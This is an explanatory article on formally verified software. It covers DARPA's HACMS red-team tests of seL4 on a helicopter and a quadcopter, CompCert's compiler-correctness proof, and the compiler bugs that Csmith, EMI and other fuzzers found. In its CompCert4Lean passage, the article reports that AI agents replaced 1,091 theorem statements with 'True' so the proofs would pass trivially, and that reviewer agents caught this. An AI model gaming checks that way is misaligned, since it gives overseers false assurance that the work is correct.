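It is unclear how long the attackers had root access. Fisher and colleagues describe the remote attack and the root attack as parts of one six-week assessment. In DARPA's account, the Red Team received access to the partition only after a first round of attempts had failed, and DARPA doesn't say how long the second round lasted.

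The helicopter flew with seL4 in July 2015, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. Heiser summarized the security tests in Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*, saying that attackers could compromise parts of the system while "the essential controls remain intact".

### Phase 3: attacks during flight

In the third phase, the team extended the work to the helicopter's flight computer. Boeing rewrote the computer's input and output code in Ivory, along with the outer control loops, which set targets for the faster inner loops. The team also added a geofence, a monitor that overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. Fisher and colleagues write that the team proved the functional correctness of the geofence and of the software that determines whether the helicopter is on the ground.

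In February 2017, the helicopter took off from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, and flew a planned route while two attacks ran on board:

- A compromised maintenance device, plugged into the USB socket normally used for data logging, injected a virus. The virus tried to spread from the logging software to the rest of the mission software and disable the camera.
- Malicious camera software tried to change the helicopter's route so that it would enter simulated restricted airspace. This represented a supplier who had delivered a camera with malware already installed.

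Cofer and colleagues report that the upgraded software stopped both attacks. According to Klein and colleagues, the attacks compromised some subsystems but could not affect the aircraft's safe operation, and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

The USB attack went beyond the original threat model, since someone has to plug in the device. But the flight demonstrated only two attacks, both chosen by the team in advance, and a defence that stops those may fail against a third. The weeks the Red Team spent looking for any way in are much better evidence of security.

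The published accounts of the flights differ. Klein and colleagues describe one safety pilot, while DARPA writes that two test pilots were on board and that it was willing to risk their lives. DARPA also writes that the Red Team tried again to break out of the Linux partition while the helicopter was in the air. Klein and colleagues likewise connect the in-flight camera attack with the Red Team's root access, but Cofer and colleagues describe it as a simulated supply-chain attack with a specific goal. The only in-flight Red Team attack that Fisher and colleagues report was on the quadcopter. The accounts may describe different flights, or DARPA's may combine several events. The aircraft stayed under control in every account.

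### What the Red Team still found

*DARPA program makes progress with aircraft cyber security research* (Aviation Today, May 2016) reported that the attackers had not broken into anything HACMS had developed. Cofer and colleagues also conclude that the Red Team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. They quote the Red Team's statement that its final assessment of the verified components found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or failures of isolation.

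The Red Team did reach that verdict. Draper calls the progress revolutionary, but says in the same report that the final vehicles still had vulnerabilities, and describes three kinds.

In some cases the specification did not match what people wanted. The Red Team got one aircraft to violate its geofence, and made a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its software poorly modeled how quickly the vehicle could slow down. Draper doesn't say which aircraft it was. If it was the helicopter, the attackers defeated software that had been proved functionally correct, without finding any error in the proof.

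Communications were a bigger problem. For nearly every critical communications weakness in the original vehicles, the Red Team found a corresponding critical vulnerability in the final ones. Draper does not regard this as a failure of the HACMS tools, because nobody had claimed they provided proven cryptographic protection and the programme had ruled much of this area out of scope.

The Red Team had earlier found a replay attack against an early version of the quadcopter's communication software, which illustrates how a communications flaw can survive a proof. In a replay attack, someone records a genuine message and sends it again later. The copy is well formed and validly authenticated, so software can obey it and still satisfy the rule that it must drop every malformed or unauthenticated message. To exclude replays, the specification would also have to require that the software act on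 each message only once. People found the flaw while preparing a formal model, and Draper then showed that the team's automatic tools could find it too.

The last kind of problem was misuse of the tools. Engineers who were not experts in formal methods could overestimate what a tool guaranteed and so build an insecure system. This is a serious concern because the method's main appeal is that ordinary engineers can use it.

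Draper only outlines these findings and leaves the details to separate assessment reports, so they are hard to reconcile fully with Fisher's statement that the Red Team could not disrupt the rebuilt vehicles in any test after the first. Most likely, the programme did not count attacks outside its scope. Either way, the attackers failed to break isolation but still found ways to attack the vehicles.

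### The 2021 trial at DEF CON

On 6 August 2021, DARPA took the SMACCMcopter to DEF CON, a large hacker conference, and invited attendees to attack it. Gernot Heiser (2021) announced a week later that seL4 had defeated them "comprehensively", and DARPA also lists the event as an unsuccessful attempt to hack the system.

Neither states the rules, how many people took part, how long each had, or whether anyone started with access to the Linux partition. An attack by conference visitors with a few hours and no preparation would be a much weaker test than one by a professional team with six weeks and the source code. Without those details, the trial adds little to the earlier results.

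### What "verified helicopter" overstates

Most of the software on the helicopter had no proof of functional correctness. The flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a formal proof, because of the hardware Boeing used. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. The camera software and its copy of Linux were unverified by design, and the Ivory components were memory-safe but mostly not proved correct.

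The proofs about how the system fits together also had gaps. The team had not verified most of the Trusted Build tool, although it had verified the code that the tool generates for communication between seL4 components. The proof about the program that sets up the initial capabilities covered a detailed model of the program but not its code. The team connected the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole aircraft only by an informal argument.

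Even the kernel's proof may not have applied to the helicopter. Cofer and colleagues write that the original mission computer had an x86 processor, and they don't mention a change. In 2018, Klein and colleagues listed current proofs only for 32-bit Arm processors. The proof about compiled instructions also began on 32-bit Arm, according to the seL4 blog microkerneldude. If Boeing kept the x86 processor, the helicopter flew with a version of seL4 that shared much of its code with the verified version but had no completed proof.

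The proofs covered the quadcopter better, though not completely. Its mission computer had a Cortex-A15, a 32-bit Arm processor, and ran Linux in a virtual machine. For that kind of configuration, Klein and colleagues list a proof of functional correctness but none of integrity or confidentiality, which are still unproved. The Linux partition also had access to hardware drivers, and the kernel's proofs assume that devices don't write to memory they shouldn't. In the third phase, the team added real-time extensions to the kernel, and Klein and colleagues don't list that version as proved.

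DARPA writes that the attackers in the helicopter's camera partition were "mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck". DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* goes further and suggests that nobody can hack software proven to do what it should and nothing it shouldn't. The published proofs did not support either claim for these aircraft. The attackers did remain stuck, but that was partly an experimental result about code and hardware that no theorem covered.

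A similar retrofit today can get closer to what DARPA described. Collins Aerospace (2025) has completed an initial integration of seL4 with its aircraft mission software, which supports 64-bit Arm and x86. seL4's 64-bit Arm version now has both security proofs.

### How much the proof contributed

The Red Team compared the original vehicles with rebuilt versions in which the builders had added authentication and encryption, replaced C with a memory-safe language, separated the components, removed unnecessary connections, and put a verified kernel underneath. The tests show that these changes together worked far better than the original designs, but they don't measure how much each change contributed.

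For remote attacks, most of the improvement probably came from measures that don't require a proof of functional correctness. Authentication alone would have stopped the original hijacking of the quadcopter. Memory-safe code and better separation address the kind of problems that let the attackers into the helicopter. The quadcopter also survived its first six-week test before it had seL4.

The kernel mattered most in the root-access test, where the attackers were already past the encryption and could run any code they liked. The main defence left was separation, which depended on the kernel. By a rule of thumb Heiser cites, an unverified kernel of seL4's size would have 10 to 30 bugs, and one in the right place could have let the attackers escape their partition. But many bugs are useless to an attacker, and a well-designed unverified microkernel might also have survived the six weeks.

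Where the proof applies and its assumptions hold, attackers would find no mismatch between the kernel's code and its specification, however long they searched. The HACMS tests were too short to demonstrate this advantage. To isolate the proof's contribution, DARPA would have had to give the same attackers the same aircraft with an unverified microkernel, and let them search long enough for the difference to show.

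## How the CompCert compiler is proved correct

CompCert's proof covers every program it compiles, whereas the seL4 team checked GCC's output for a single kernel. Xavier Leroy set out the theorem and the method in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* in 2009, a year after CompCert's first public release.

A compiler works in three stages. The front end reads the source text, checks that it is valid C, and turns it into a tree for the later stages. The middle end optimises the program, which means rewriting it into an equivalent one that should run faster. The back end chooses processor instructions and decides which values to keep in registers, the few storage slots inside the processor. It produces assembly code, which two more programs, the assembler and the linker, turn into an executable file.

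A compiler that doesn't optimise can translate each statement on its own, but an optimiser changes statements based on what it has deduced about the rest of the program, such as that a variable always holds 4 at this point or that nothing uses a result. If the deduction is wrong on even one path through the program, the compiler silently produces wrong code from a correct source. The compiler researcher John Regehr estimated that the GCC and Clang of about 2013, with their optimisers on, would miscompile a few out of every million random programs. Some makers of safety-critical software avoid the problem by turning off all optimisations and reviewing the assembly code by hand, which takes time and leaves the program slower.

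### The semantic preservation theorem

Let S be a source program, C the compiled program, and B a behaviour that someone outside the program could observe. S ⇓ B means that S can behave in the way B describes. CompCert's theorem is:

for all S, C and B: if Comp(S) = OK(C), S is safe, and C ⇓ B, then S ⇓ B

- Comp(S) = OK(C) means that the compiler finished without reporting an error and produced C. It may refuse a program. Leroy points out that a compiler that refused every program would satisfy the theorem, so developers still need tests to find out whether it compiles the programs people want.
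- "S is safe" means that no possible run of S reaches undefined behaviour, such as reading outside an array. Many optimisations need this condition. If a program divides by zero and never uses the result, an optimiser may delete the division, and the compiled program then carries on where the source program would have failed.
- B contains the program's inputs and outputs in order, and whether and how the program ends. It leaves out running time and memory use.
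- The conclusion, S ⇓ B, means that the source allows whatever the compiled program does. The compiled program doesn't have to show every behaviour the source allows. For example, C often lets the compiler choose the order in which to evaluate the parts of an expression, and the compiler picks one.

If the source program S is safe, every behaviour of the compiled program C is also a behaviour of S (beh(C) ⊆ beh(S) in the notation used for seL4). C therefore refines S, and any property proved for all of S's behaviours also holds for C.

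The safety condition matters for security because a C program that an attacker can push into a buffer overflow is not safe, and CompCert does nothing to stop the attack. CompCert's manual gives a slightly stronger theorem that also covers unsafe programs, but only until they go wrong.

### One proof for each pass

According to its manual, CompCert translates C into assembly code in 15 passes, using eight intermediate languages along the way. Each language has a formal semantics (a mathematical definition of what its programs do), and each pass has its own correctness proof. The 15 proofs chain together into one theorem, as refinements do. Leroy used more languages than a compiler normally needs because many small differences were easier to reason about separately.

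The proofs work by simulation. A running program goes through a series of states, each of which records the current instruction, the values of the variables and the contents of memory. The person writing the proof defines a relation ~ between states of the program before the pass and states of the program after it. They show that the two starting states are related, and that when the original finishes, the transformed program finishes with the same exit code. The main work is to show that each step preserves the relation:

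if s₁ ~ s₂ and s₁ steps to s₁′, then s₂ steps to some s₂′ with the same input and output, and s₁′ ~ s₂′

Related states therefore lead to related states for as long as the program runs, so the proof only needs to cover one step from an arbitrary pair of related states, rather than whole executions.

This shows that the compiled program can do what the source does, but the theorem requires that it do nothing else. Leroy derives the second claim from the first using the fact that the assembly code is deterministic. Given the same inputs, the code can run in only one way, so if it can match the source's behaviour, it can't behave differently.

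Many passes don't keep the steps one to one. The argument barely changes if one step of the original becomes several instructions, but passes that delete steps need more care. If the relation lets the compiled program stand still while the original takes a step, the proof could pair an original that loops forever without output with a compiled program that is stuck. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) prevents this by giving each state of the original a measure, such as a whole number, that must fall whenever the compiled program stands still. Since a whole number can't fall forever, the compiled program must eventually take a step.

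### Constant propagation on three lines

Constant propagation replaces a calculation with its result when the compiler can work out the result in advance. In this example, n is an input whose value the compiler cannot know:

| Line | Original | Optimised | Known facts before the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 4 | x = 4 | none |
| 2 | y = x + 3 | y = 7 | x = 4 |
| 3 | z = y * n | z = 7 * n | x = 4, y = 7 |

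An analysis first produces the facts in the last column, and the pass then uses them to rewrite the code. In the proof, two states are related if both programs are at the same line, all variables and memory have the same values in both, and those values agree with the facts for that line.

There are no facts before line 1, so any values agree. Line 1 is the same in both programs and sets x to 4, which matches the facts before line 2.

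At line 2, the original program adds 3 to x, which is 4 because the states are related, and stores 7 in y. The optimised program stores 7 directly. Neither program has produced any output, both now have the same values, and y agrees with the new fact. At line 3, the original program multiplies y by n and the optimised program multiplies 7 by n. The results are equal for every n because y is 7. The analysis records nothing about z, so there is no new fact to check.

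Leroy makes this argument once for each kind of instruction, which covers every program. The proof must also show that the compiler's arithmetic gives the same answers as the running program's, including when a sum is too large for a machine integer.

If a loop further down sets x to 5 and jumps back to line 2, y should be 8 the second time, but the optimised program would still store 7. A compiler whose analysis overlooked the jump would have a wrong-code bug that appeared only in programs with such a loop. An attempt to prove that compiler correct would fail at the jump, because the program arrives at line 2 with x = 5 while the recorded fact is x = 4, so the new states are not related. Leroy requires the facts for a line to hold on every path that reaches it. The analysis must therefore treat x as unknown, and the pass leaves line 2 unchanged.

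The facts have to be true, but the analysis can miss some. If it doesn't finish within a very large fixed number of rounds, it treats every variable as unknown, which in effect switches the optimisation off.

### Proving a pass or checking its output

Some algorithms are much harder to prove correct than their results are to check. For these, CompCert uses translation validation, the method that the seL4 team applied to GCC's output. CompCert's developers leave the algorithm unproved, write a checker that compares the program before and after the pass, and prove the checker correct:

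if Validate(S, C) = true, then C preserves the behaviour of S

If the checker rejects the result, compilation stops with an error. A bug in the unproved algorithm can therefore make the compiler fail, but can't make the compiler produce wrong code. Leroy shows that the algorithm and the checker together meet the same standard as a proved pass. However, the checker may reject correct translations, because no checker can recognise them all.

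CompCert uses this method mainly for register allocation. Until that pass, a program can have any number of variables, but a PowerPC processor has 32 integer registers and a 32-bit Arm processor has 16. The allocator assigns each variable to a register or, if none is free, to a slot in memory. Two variables must not share a register while the program still needs both values. In the original three lines above, if nothing after line 2 reads x, the allocator can assign y to x's register.

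Register allocation can be drawn as a graph in which each variable is a point and a line joins any two variables that must not share a register. Assigning registers then means colouring the points so that joined points get different colours. Finding a colouring that makes good use of the registers is hard, and CompCert leaves it to an unproved heuristic written in the programming language OCaml. A checker can easily verify the result by comparing the colours at the two ends of each line. The 2009 version's checker did this and also confirmed that integers and floating-point numbers went to registers of the right type. In 2013 the developers replaced the allocator, and the checker now validates the rewritten code as a whole.

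The simulation proof needs a new relation, since a variable's register may later hold something else. Write R(r) for the value of variable r, φ(r) for its assigned register or slot, and R′ for the values in those places. Leroy requires

R(r) = R′(φ(r)) for every variable r whose value the program still needs

The weaker condition allows sharing as long as the program doesn't read the old value again, whereas requiring equality for all variables would make sharing impossible.

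*Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (Rinard, 2026) compares the work of fully proving compiler optimisations correct with that of relying on a proved checker. Under Rinard's supervision, an AI coding agent wrote three optimisations for a small Fortran-like language, each in both ways. Constant propagation took the agent 9 hours 40 minutes with a full proof and 1 hour 10 minutes with the checker. Across the three optimisations, full proof took roughly eight to twenty times as long. The ratio fell to about four when Rinard included the work of improving the checker, but later optimisations can reuse those improvements.

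The effect on compile time depended on the program. For constant propagation on the smallest benchmark, the checked version took nearly three times as long as the proved one and spent almost all of that time on checking. On the largest, the proved version took about ten times as long as the checked one, because the agent had chosen slower algorithms that were easier to reason about. These results come from one agent working on a simple language, but they fit CompCert's practice of proving the simpler passes and checking the complicated ones.

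### What the theorem does not cover

CompCert's trusted computing base is smaller than it was in 2011, when the Csmith researchers published their tests. The table is based on CompCert's manual and release history.

| Part | 2011 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessor | Outside the proof | Outside |
| Parser | Outside | Proved since 2014, apart from a preliminary step |
| Type checking and elaboration | Outside | Type checker proved since 2015; elaboration outside |
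| Floating-point arithmetic | Not fully formalised | Proved since 2012 |
| Separately compiled files | Outside | Covered since 2016 |
| Bit fields (values packed into parts of a word) | Outside | Proved since 2021 |
| Assembler and linker | Outside | Outside, with an optional check |
| Extraction to OCaml, and OCaml itself | Trusted | Trusted |
| Models of C and of the processors | Trusted | Trusted |
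| Rocq's proof checker | Trusted | Trusted |

According to the manual, the proof covers about 90 percent of the compiler's algorithms, including all the optimisations and all the code generation.

Some of the unproved parts, such as the preprocessor, which pastes in other files and expands abbreviations, are hard to prove correct because they have no mathematical specification. Elaboration, which simplifies the parsed program and adds type information, is more of a practical risk, because if it makes a mistake, the proved passes will faithfully translate the wrong program. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) describes a case in which CompCert confused two variables of the same name and made an array three bytes long instead of four.

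After compilation, an ordinary assembler and linker turn CompCert's assembly code into an executable. AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, describes a separate tool called Valex in *The structure of CompCert*. Valex compares the finished executable with the assembly code that CompCert generated. AbsInt offers this check as extra assurance, not as part of the proof.

The developers wrote most of CompCert in Rocq's programming language, where they could reason about it directly. Rocq must therefore translate this code into OCaml, a step called extraction, before the OCaml compiler can turn it into an executable program. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no extraction bug that could make CompCert miscompile a program, but they add that extraction has had little testing because few other large projects use it.

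Monniaux and Boulmé also point out a less obvious assumption. Rocq treats the unproved OCaml routines, such as the register allocator, as mathematical functions that always return the same output for the same input. But an OCaml routine can keep data between calls and return a different output the second time, which would contradict the proof. The register allocator does keep some such data. They think this is unlikely to lead to wrong code, since CompCert would have to call a routine twice with the same input and then rely on the outputs being equal, but they can't rule it out.

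Leroy considers the models the most delicate part. If the formal definition of C differs from what programmers expect, or the definition of an Arm instruction differs from what the chip does, the theorem remains true but describes the wrong thing. The memory model also unrealistically assumes that memory never runs out, so a compiled program can exhaust its stack and crash without contradicting the theorem.

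The definition of C is also why seL4's developers stayed with GCC. Gernot Heiser, quoted by Monniaux and Boulmé, argues that CompCert would not complete seL4's chain of proofs, because nobody has shown that CompCert and the kernel's proof in Isabelle/HOL make the same assumptions about C.

### Cost and speed

The compiler that Leroy described in 2009 took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. About 14 percent of those lines were the compiler's algorithms, 10 percent defined the languages, and 76 percent were the correctness proof. That is five to six lines of proof for each line of compiler, compared with 48 for seL4.

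Leroy found that many routine translations, which textbooks treat as obvious, were surprisingly hard to prove correct. In a reply to Regehr, he wrote that 64-bit integers had been more painful to add than function inlining, an optimisation that copies a function's code into the place that calls it. Inlining needed one general argument, but 64-bit integers added new cases everywhere, from the definition of C to the register allocator.

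AI agents are making such proofs much faster to write. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, had an agent prove correct one pass of CertiCoq, a verified compiler for Rocq's own language. The agent produced about 7,800 lines in roughly 96 hours. Human experts had needed several months for a similar pass, though the agent had their proof as a template.

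In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved the whole verified core of CompCert, by then 149,000 lines, from Rocq to Lean. One expert directing many AI agents in parallel finished in about six weeks, and only three of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction. But the first review of the translated definitions found that agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with "True", which is trivial to prove, so Lean would have accepted the proofs. The reviewers, also AI agents, caught the errors by comparing each statement with the original.

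CompCert produces reasonably fast code even though it is proved correct. In 2009, on a small set of test programs, its code ran on average 7 percent slower than GCC's at optimisation level 1 and 12 percent slower than GCC's at level 2. According to the current manual, its code is about 10 percent slower than GCC's at level 1. The difference is larger for programs that work with large matrices, because CompCert does not yet optimise loops. Its code is still about twice as fast as GCC's with optimisations off, which is the relevant comparison for developers who would otherwise turn optimisations off for safety.

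Some of the remaining gap may close as agents write optimisations together with their proofs. Wang and colleagues gave an agent 24 hours to improve the Lean version. Programs compiled with the improved version ran 11.7 percent faster than with the original CompCert on a set of small tests and 6.9 percent faster on ten larger ones, with the correctness theorem intact. An agent given the same time to improve the Rocq version gained only about 2 percent on either set. Wang and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the difference may not be due to Lean.

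In March 2026, CompCert was qualified for a flight computer on ATR 42 and 72 airliners. According to its developers, this was the first time that using a particular compiler had earned credit towards the certification of critical avionics software.

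## What random testing with Csmith found in CompCert

If CompCert's theorem is true and its assumptions hold, a fuzzer should find wrong-code bugs only in the parts of the compiler that the proof leaves out. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested this with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Over three years they ran it against 11 compilers and reported more than 325 bugs. Csmith found several bugs in CompCert, including six in the front end that silently produced wrong code, although people sometimes say it found none.

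### Random programs with only one correct output

To recognise a wrong-code bug, testers need a program whose correct output doesn't depend on the compiler. C makes such programs hard to generate at random. The C99 standard describes 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as signed overflow, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose, for example, the order in which to evaluate a function's arguments. If a random program depends on any of these, its output can differ between two correct compilers.

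Very simple programs would avoid the problem but would hardly exercise an optimiser. Csmith instead builds complicated programs one piece at a time and checks each piece before keeping it:

1. It picks a kind of statement or expression at random from a table of probabilities, and picks again if C doesn't allow that choice at that point.
2. It picks the variables, types and functions that the new piece needs, or creates them.
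3. It works out where each pointer could point and which variables the new piece could read or write.
4. It keeps the piece if it is safe, and otherwise discards it and tries again.

Suppose Csmith is generating the sum `p + func()`, and `func` may change the variable `p`. The result depends on whether the program reads `p` before or after the call, and C doesn't specify the order. Csmith detects the conflict, discards the call and generates something else.

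Some hazards depend on values the program computes as it runs, so Csmith adds checks to the generated program. Special functions replace arithmetic operations that might overflow. If an array index could have any value, the program divides it by the array's length and uses the remainder, which is always in range.

Loops need extra care because a later statement can make an earlier one unsafe. If the first statement in a loop writes through a pointer and the last sets that pointer to null, the write can work on the first pass and fail on the second. After generating a loop, Csmith analyses the whole loop and deletes statements from the end until it is safe.

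### Finding the wrong answer by majority vote

Every Csmith program ends by printing a checksum, a number computed from the final values of its non-pointer global variables. The testers compile the program with several compilers, run the results and compare the checksums. If the compilers are correct, the checksums must all match, so any difference reveals a bug. With three or more compilers, the testers assume that the majority is right. This method, called differential testing, provides a bug oracle without a written specification.

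If most of the compilers made the same mistake, the vote would pick the wrong checksum, and the testers would not notice a mistake that every compiler made. Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers print the same wrong checksum. They suggest this is because most bugs are in passes that work on a compiler's internal version of the program, and these versions differ widely between compilers.

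The Csmith researchers reported 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the framework behind the Clang compiler. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Each of the five commercial compilers crashed and produced wrong code within a few hours of testing.

Developers had traced 66 of the 79 GCC bugs to a stage of the compiler: 49 to the middle end (the optimiser), 17 to the back end and none to the front end. The most common cause was a faulty safety check, the test that decides whether an optimisation is allowed. For example, one version of GCC replaced `(x / -1) != 1` with 0, meaning false, because its check wrongly detected an overflow, although the expression is true for nearly every value of x. A correctness proof has to justify each of these checks, so CompCert should do best in the middle end, where GCC had the most bugs.

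### The errors in CompCert

Yang (2014), in *Random Testing of Open Source C Compilers*, writes that the team tested CompCert versions 1.6 to 1.8 in 2010, at first on a PlayStation because it had a PowerPC processor. The first wrong-code bug appeared in this function:

`int bar (unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }`

In C, `1 && x` is a signed integer even though x is unsigned. It equals 0 if x is 0 and 1 otherwise. Since −1 is less than both values, the function should always return 1, but CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC generated code that returned 0. An unsigned comparison would give that answer, because converting −1 to an unsigned 32-bit number produces 4,294,967,295.

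This bug and five others like it were in unverified front-end code. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover C's rules for converting between integer types.

Two more bugs involved the verified back end. When a function needed a lot of stack space, CompCert could generate an instruction such as `stwu r1, -44432(r1)`, which reserves 44,432 bytes. The PowerPC instruction has only 16 bits for this number, so the number can't go below −32,768. CompCert's model of the processor left out that limit, so the instruction was correct according to the model. The unverified assembler rejected it. If the assembler had instead kept only the lowest 16 bits, the program would have moved its stack pointer 21,104 bytes in the wrong direction.

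Csmith also made the compiler crash in a few cases. Yang reports another wrong-code bug, which affected volatile variables. Hardware or other software may change these variables at any time, so the compiler must not skip reading or writing them. Yang doesn't say whether the faulty code had been proved correct.

By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six CPU-years of testing. The claim that CompCert had no bugs overstates this result, which covers only one version, after repairs, and excludes crashes. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) more carefully reports that intensive fuzzing found no bugs in the verified parts. That statement also needs a qualification, because the oversized stack instruction got through a proved back end whose processor model was incomplete.

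### How much a clean run shows

If a compiler mistranslates a random Csmith program with probability p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls below 5 percent once pn exceeds about 3. After n tests without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that p is below about 3/n. For a million tests, that bound is about three in a million.

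An unverified compiler can do about as well. Yang and colleagues also ran a million Csmith programs through GCC and LLVM versions spanning several years, each at five optimisation settings. LLVM 2.8 produced wrong code for only about two programs in a million. A compiler with that failure rate would have about a one-in-seven chance of passing a million tests in a row.

LLVM reached this rate through testing and repair. The rate for version 2.7 had been 0.03 percent, 150 times as high. When Csmith found a bug, LLVM's developers usually fixed it within a week.

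The six CPU-years of testing may support a tighter bound on CompCert's failure rate. If each test took ten seconds, for example, the team could have run about 19 million tests, which would put the rate below about one in six million, less than a tenth of LLVM 2.8's. But the six CPU-years may include tests of earlier versions that did fail. CompCert also performs fewer optimisations, so it has fewer places where bugs can occur.

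Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, later ran a million programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through CompCert 2.1, the second time with heavy function inlining. CompCert mistranslated none of them. But the comparison compilers, GCC and Clang with optimisations off, made only one error between them.

Regehr (2026), in *claude c compiler*, tested an unverified compiler written by Anthropic's Claude model. In someone else's early tests, it had mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs. Regehr looked for bugs with YARPGen, another program generator, and had an AI coding agent fix them. After 11 fixes, the compiler handled about 200,000 YARPGen programs and then about 200,000 Csmith programs without a wrong-code error. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate on Csmith programs was below about 15 in a million. Regehr still has no doubt that it contains basic bugs that neither generator can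 find. It also doesn't optimise, and most bugs in production compilers are in optimisation.

The bound applies only to the kind of program that the tests contain. In 2011 Csmith generated no floating-point numbers, strings, unions (which store different types of data in the same memory), recursive functions, function pointers or dynamic memory allocation. The testers had to restrict it further because CompCert did not accept all of C. No number of these tests would reveal a bug that affects only floating-point code.

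### Where the errors were

The location of CompCert's errors is better evidence for the value of the proof than their number. Csmith's programs passed through both the unproved front end and the proved optimisers, and they exposed six wrong-code bugs in the front end and none in the optimisers. The six bugs show that the tests could expose errors in CompCert and that its developers could make them.

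In LLVM, by contrast, only 10 of the 159 bugs that developers had traced to a stage were in the front end. CompCert's simpler optimisations probably explain part of the difference. None of these studies compared CompCert with an unproved compiler that performs the same optimisations and has had the same amount of testing, so none could measure the effect of the proof alone.

### Later methods found many more bugs in GCC and LLVM

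In *GrayC*, Even-Mendoza, Sharma and colleagues describe how compilers become "immune" to black-box fuzzers such as Csmith, which rarely find more bugs once developers have fixed the ones their programs tend to trigger. The paper's grey-box fuzzer, which changes existing programs, found 30 confirmed bugs in compilers and code analysers, 22 of them in the middle or back end. Extensive testing with Csmith found none of the 30.

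Le, Afshari and Su had earlier introduced a method usually called EMI in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*. Testers run an existing program on a chosen input, record which statements execute, and then delete or change some of those that don't. This can't affect the correct output for that input, but it can change what the optimiser does, because a compiler has to translate the program for every input. If a variant gives a different output for the chosen input, the compiler has a bug, so testers don't need a second compiler for comparison.

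Su's *EMI Testing* gives an example of a bug in GCC. The original program contained a loop with the line `h = (f == 0) ? 0 : 1 % f`, which sets h to 0 if f is 0, and otherwise to the remainder when 1 is divided by f. In the test f was 0, so the program never did the division. The testers replaced `c = 1`, a statement that did not run, with `if (h) break`. GCC then moved `1 % f` in front of the loop, because its value would be the same on every pass. The compiled program now always did the division, and crashed because f was 0.

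By Su's count, tools based on this idea led to 1,141 bug reports in three years, 643 for GCC and 498 for LLVM. Developers had fixed 636 of the bugs. Of the 147 bugs they had confirmed by March 2014, 95 were wrong-code bugs. LLVM's nearly perfect score on Csmith programs was therefore a poor measure of how many bugs it had, although some of the later bugs may have been in newer code.

The same methods produced a different pattern in CompCert. *A Systematic Impact Study* reports that intensive EMI testing, like Csmith, found nothing in the verified parts. Su lists five failures:

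- CompCert accepted an invalid program that initialised a whole array with a single number.
- Versions 2.0 and 2.4 disagreed about the value of a character constant.
- Version 2.6 crashed while expanding an operation into processor instructions.
- Version 2.7 crashed in the unproved register allocator.
- The interpreter that comes with version 2.6 returned the wrong result for a call to a printing function.

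None of these is a case of a proved pass silently producing wrong code, and crashes don't contradict the theorem.

Su's group also developed a method that fills in the variables in a small program's skeleton in every essentially different way. In about three weeks, this method found 29 crashes in CompCert. It found no wrong-code bugs there, but that is only weak evidence for the proof, because only eight of the 217 bugs it found in GCC and Clang were wrong-code bugs. At that rate, 29 bugs would include about one wrong-code bug.

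Fuzzers continue to find bugs in compilers without proofs. In a 72-hour campaign, *FeatureFuzz* (2026) found 60 bugs in GCC and 62 in LLVM, 79 of them in the front end. *FunFuzz* (2026), which uses a large language model to generate test programs, found 14 distinct failures in GCC's C front end, while two other fuzzers found nine and five. Both campaigns mainly counted crashes and other failures of the compiler itself, rather than cases where it produced wrong code. Neither these campaigns nor the GrayC tests targeted CompCert, so it has not been tested in the same way.

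### Errors that came to light after 2011

People have continued to find errors in CompCert by other means. For example, researchers extending its proof found two wrong-code bugs in version 2.4.

The first bug appeared only in a program split across two files. One file defined a constant pointer to x. The other set x to 1, wrote 0 to x through that pointer, and printed x + x. The program should have printed 0 but printed 2, because one of CompCert's analyses mishandled constant data defined in another file. The theorem did not yet cover separately compiled files.

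The second bug needed only one file. The program defined a function called `__i64_dtos`, the same name as a CompCert helper function that converts floating-point numbers to 64-bit integers. The program's version always returned 3, so converting 5.0 gave 3 instead of 5. The proof had relied on an axiom, a statement accepted without proof, that the helper functions always behaved correctly. C reserves such names for the compiler, so ordinary code was unlikely to trigger the bug. Csmith could not have found it because Csmith didn't generate floating-point numbers. In 2022, Monniaux and Boulmé reported that CompCert contained no axioms about the behaviour of external functions.

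They also describe several errors in the last steps of compilation, where unproved code turns CompCert's internal instructions into assembly text. CompCert's release notes, including AbsInt's *CompCert 3.5* (2019) and *CompCert v3.13*, describe others. The table lists the main ones.

| Error | Cause | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a block of memory on four processor types | Unproved code checked incorrectly for overlapping use of registers | Silent wrong code | Monniaux and Boulmé |
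| Some combined multiply-and-add instructions | Unproved code printed the arguments in the wrong order | Wrong instruction | Monniaux and Boulmé |
| "nand" printed as "and" in CompCert-KVX, a research version | Unproved printing code | Wrong instruction | Monniaux and Boulmé |
| Memory copies on 64-bit Arm | Unproved code ignored alignment and generated invalid offsets | The assembler rejected the code | Monniaux and Boulmé |
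| A PowerPC register and an x86 comparison flag | The processor models were wrong | None, because the generated code was correct | AbsInt |
| Tail calls in functions with a variable number of arguments | The optimisation could release the argument list too early | Potentially unsafe code | AbsInt |

The memory-copy bug could affect ordinary programs, because CompCert uses the same code to copy structures. The two printing errors went unnoticed because programs rarely use the affected instructions. Random testing found the "nand" error, which appeared only when a program contained the pattern `~(a & b)`.

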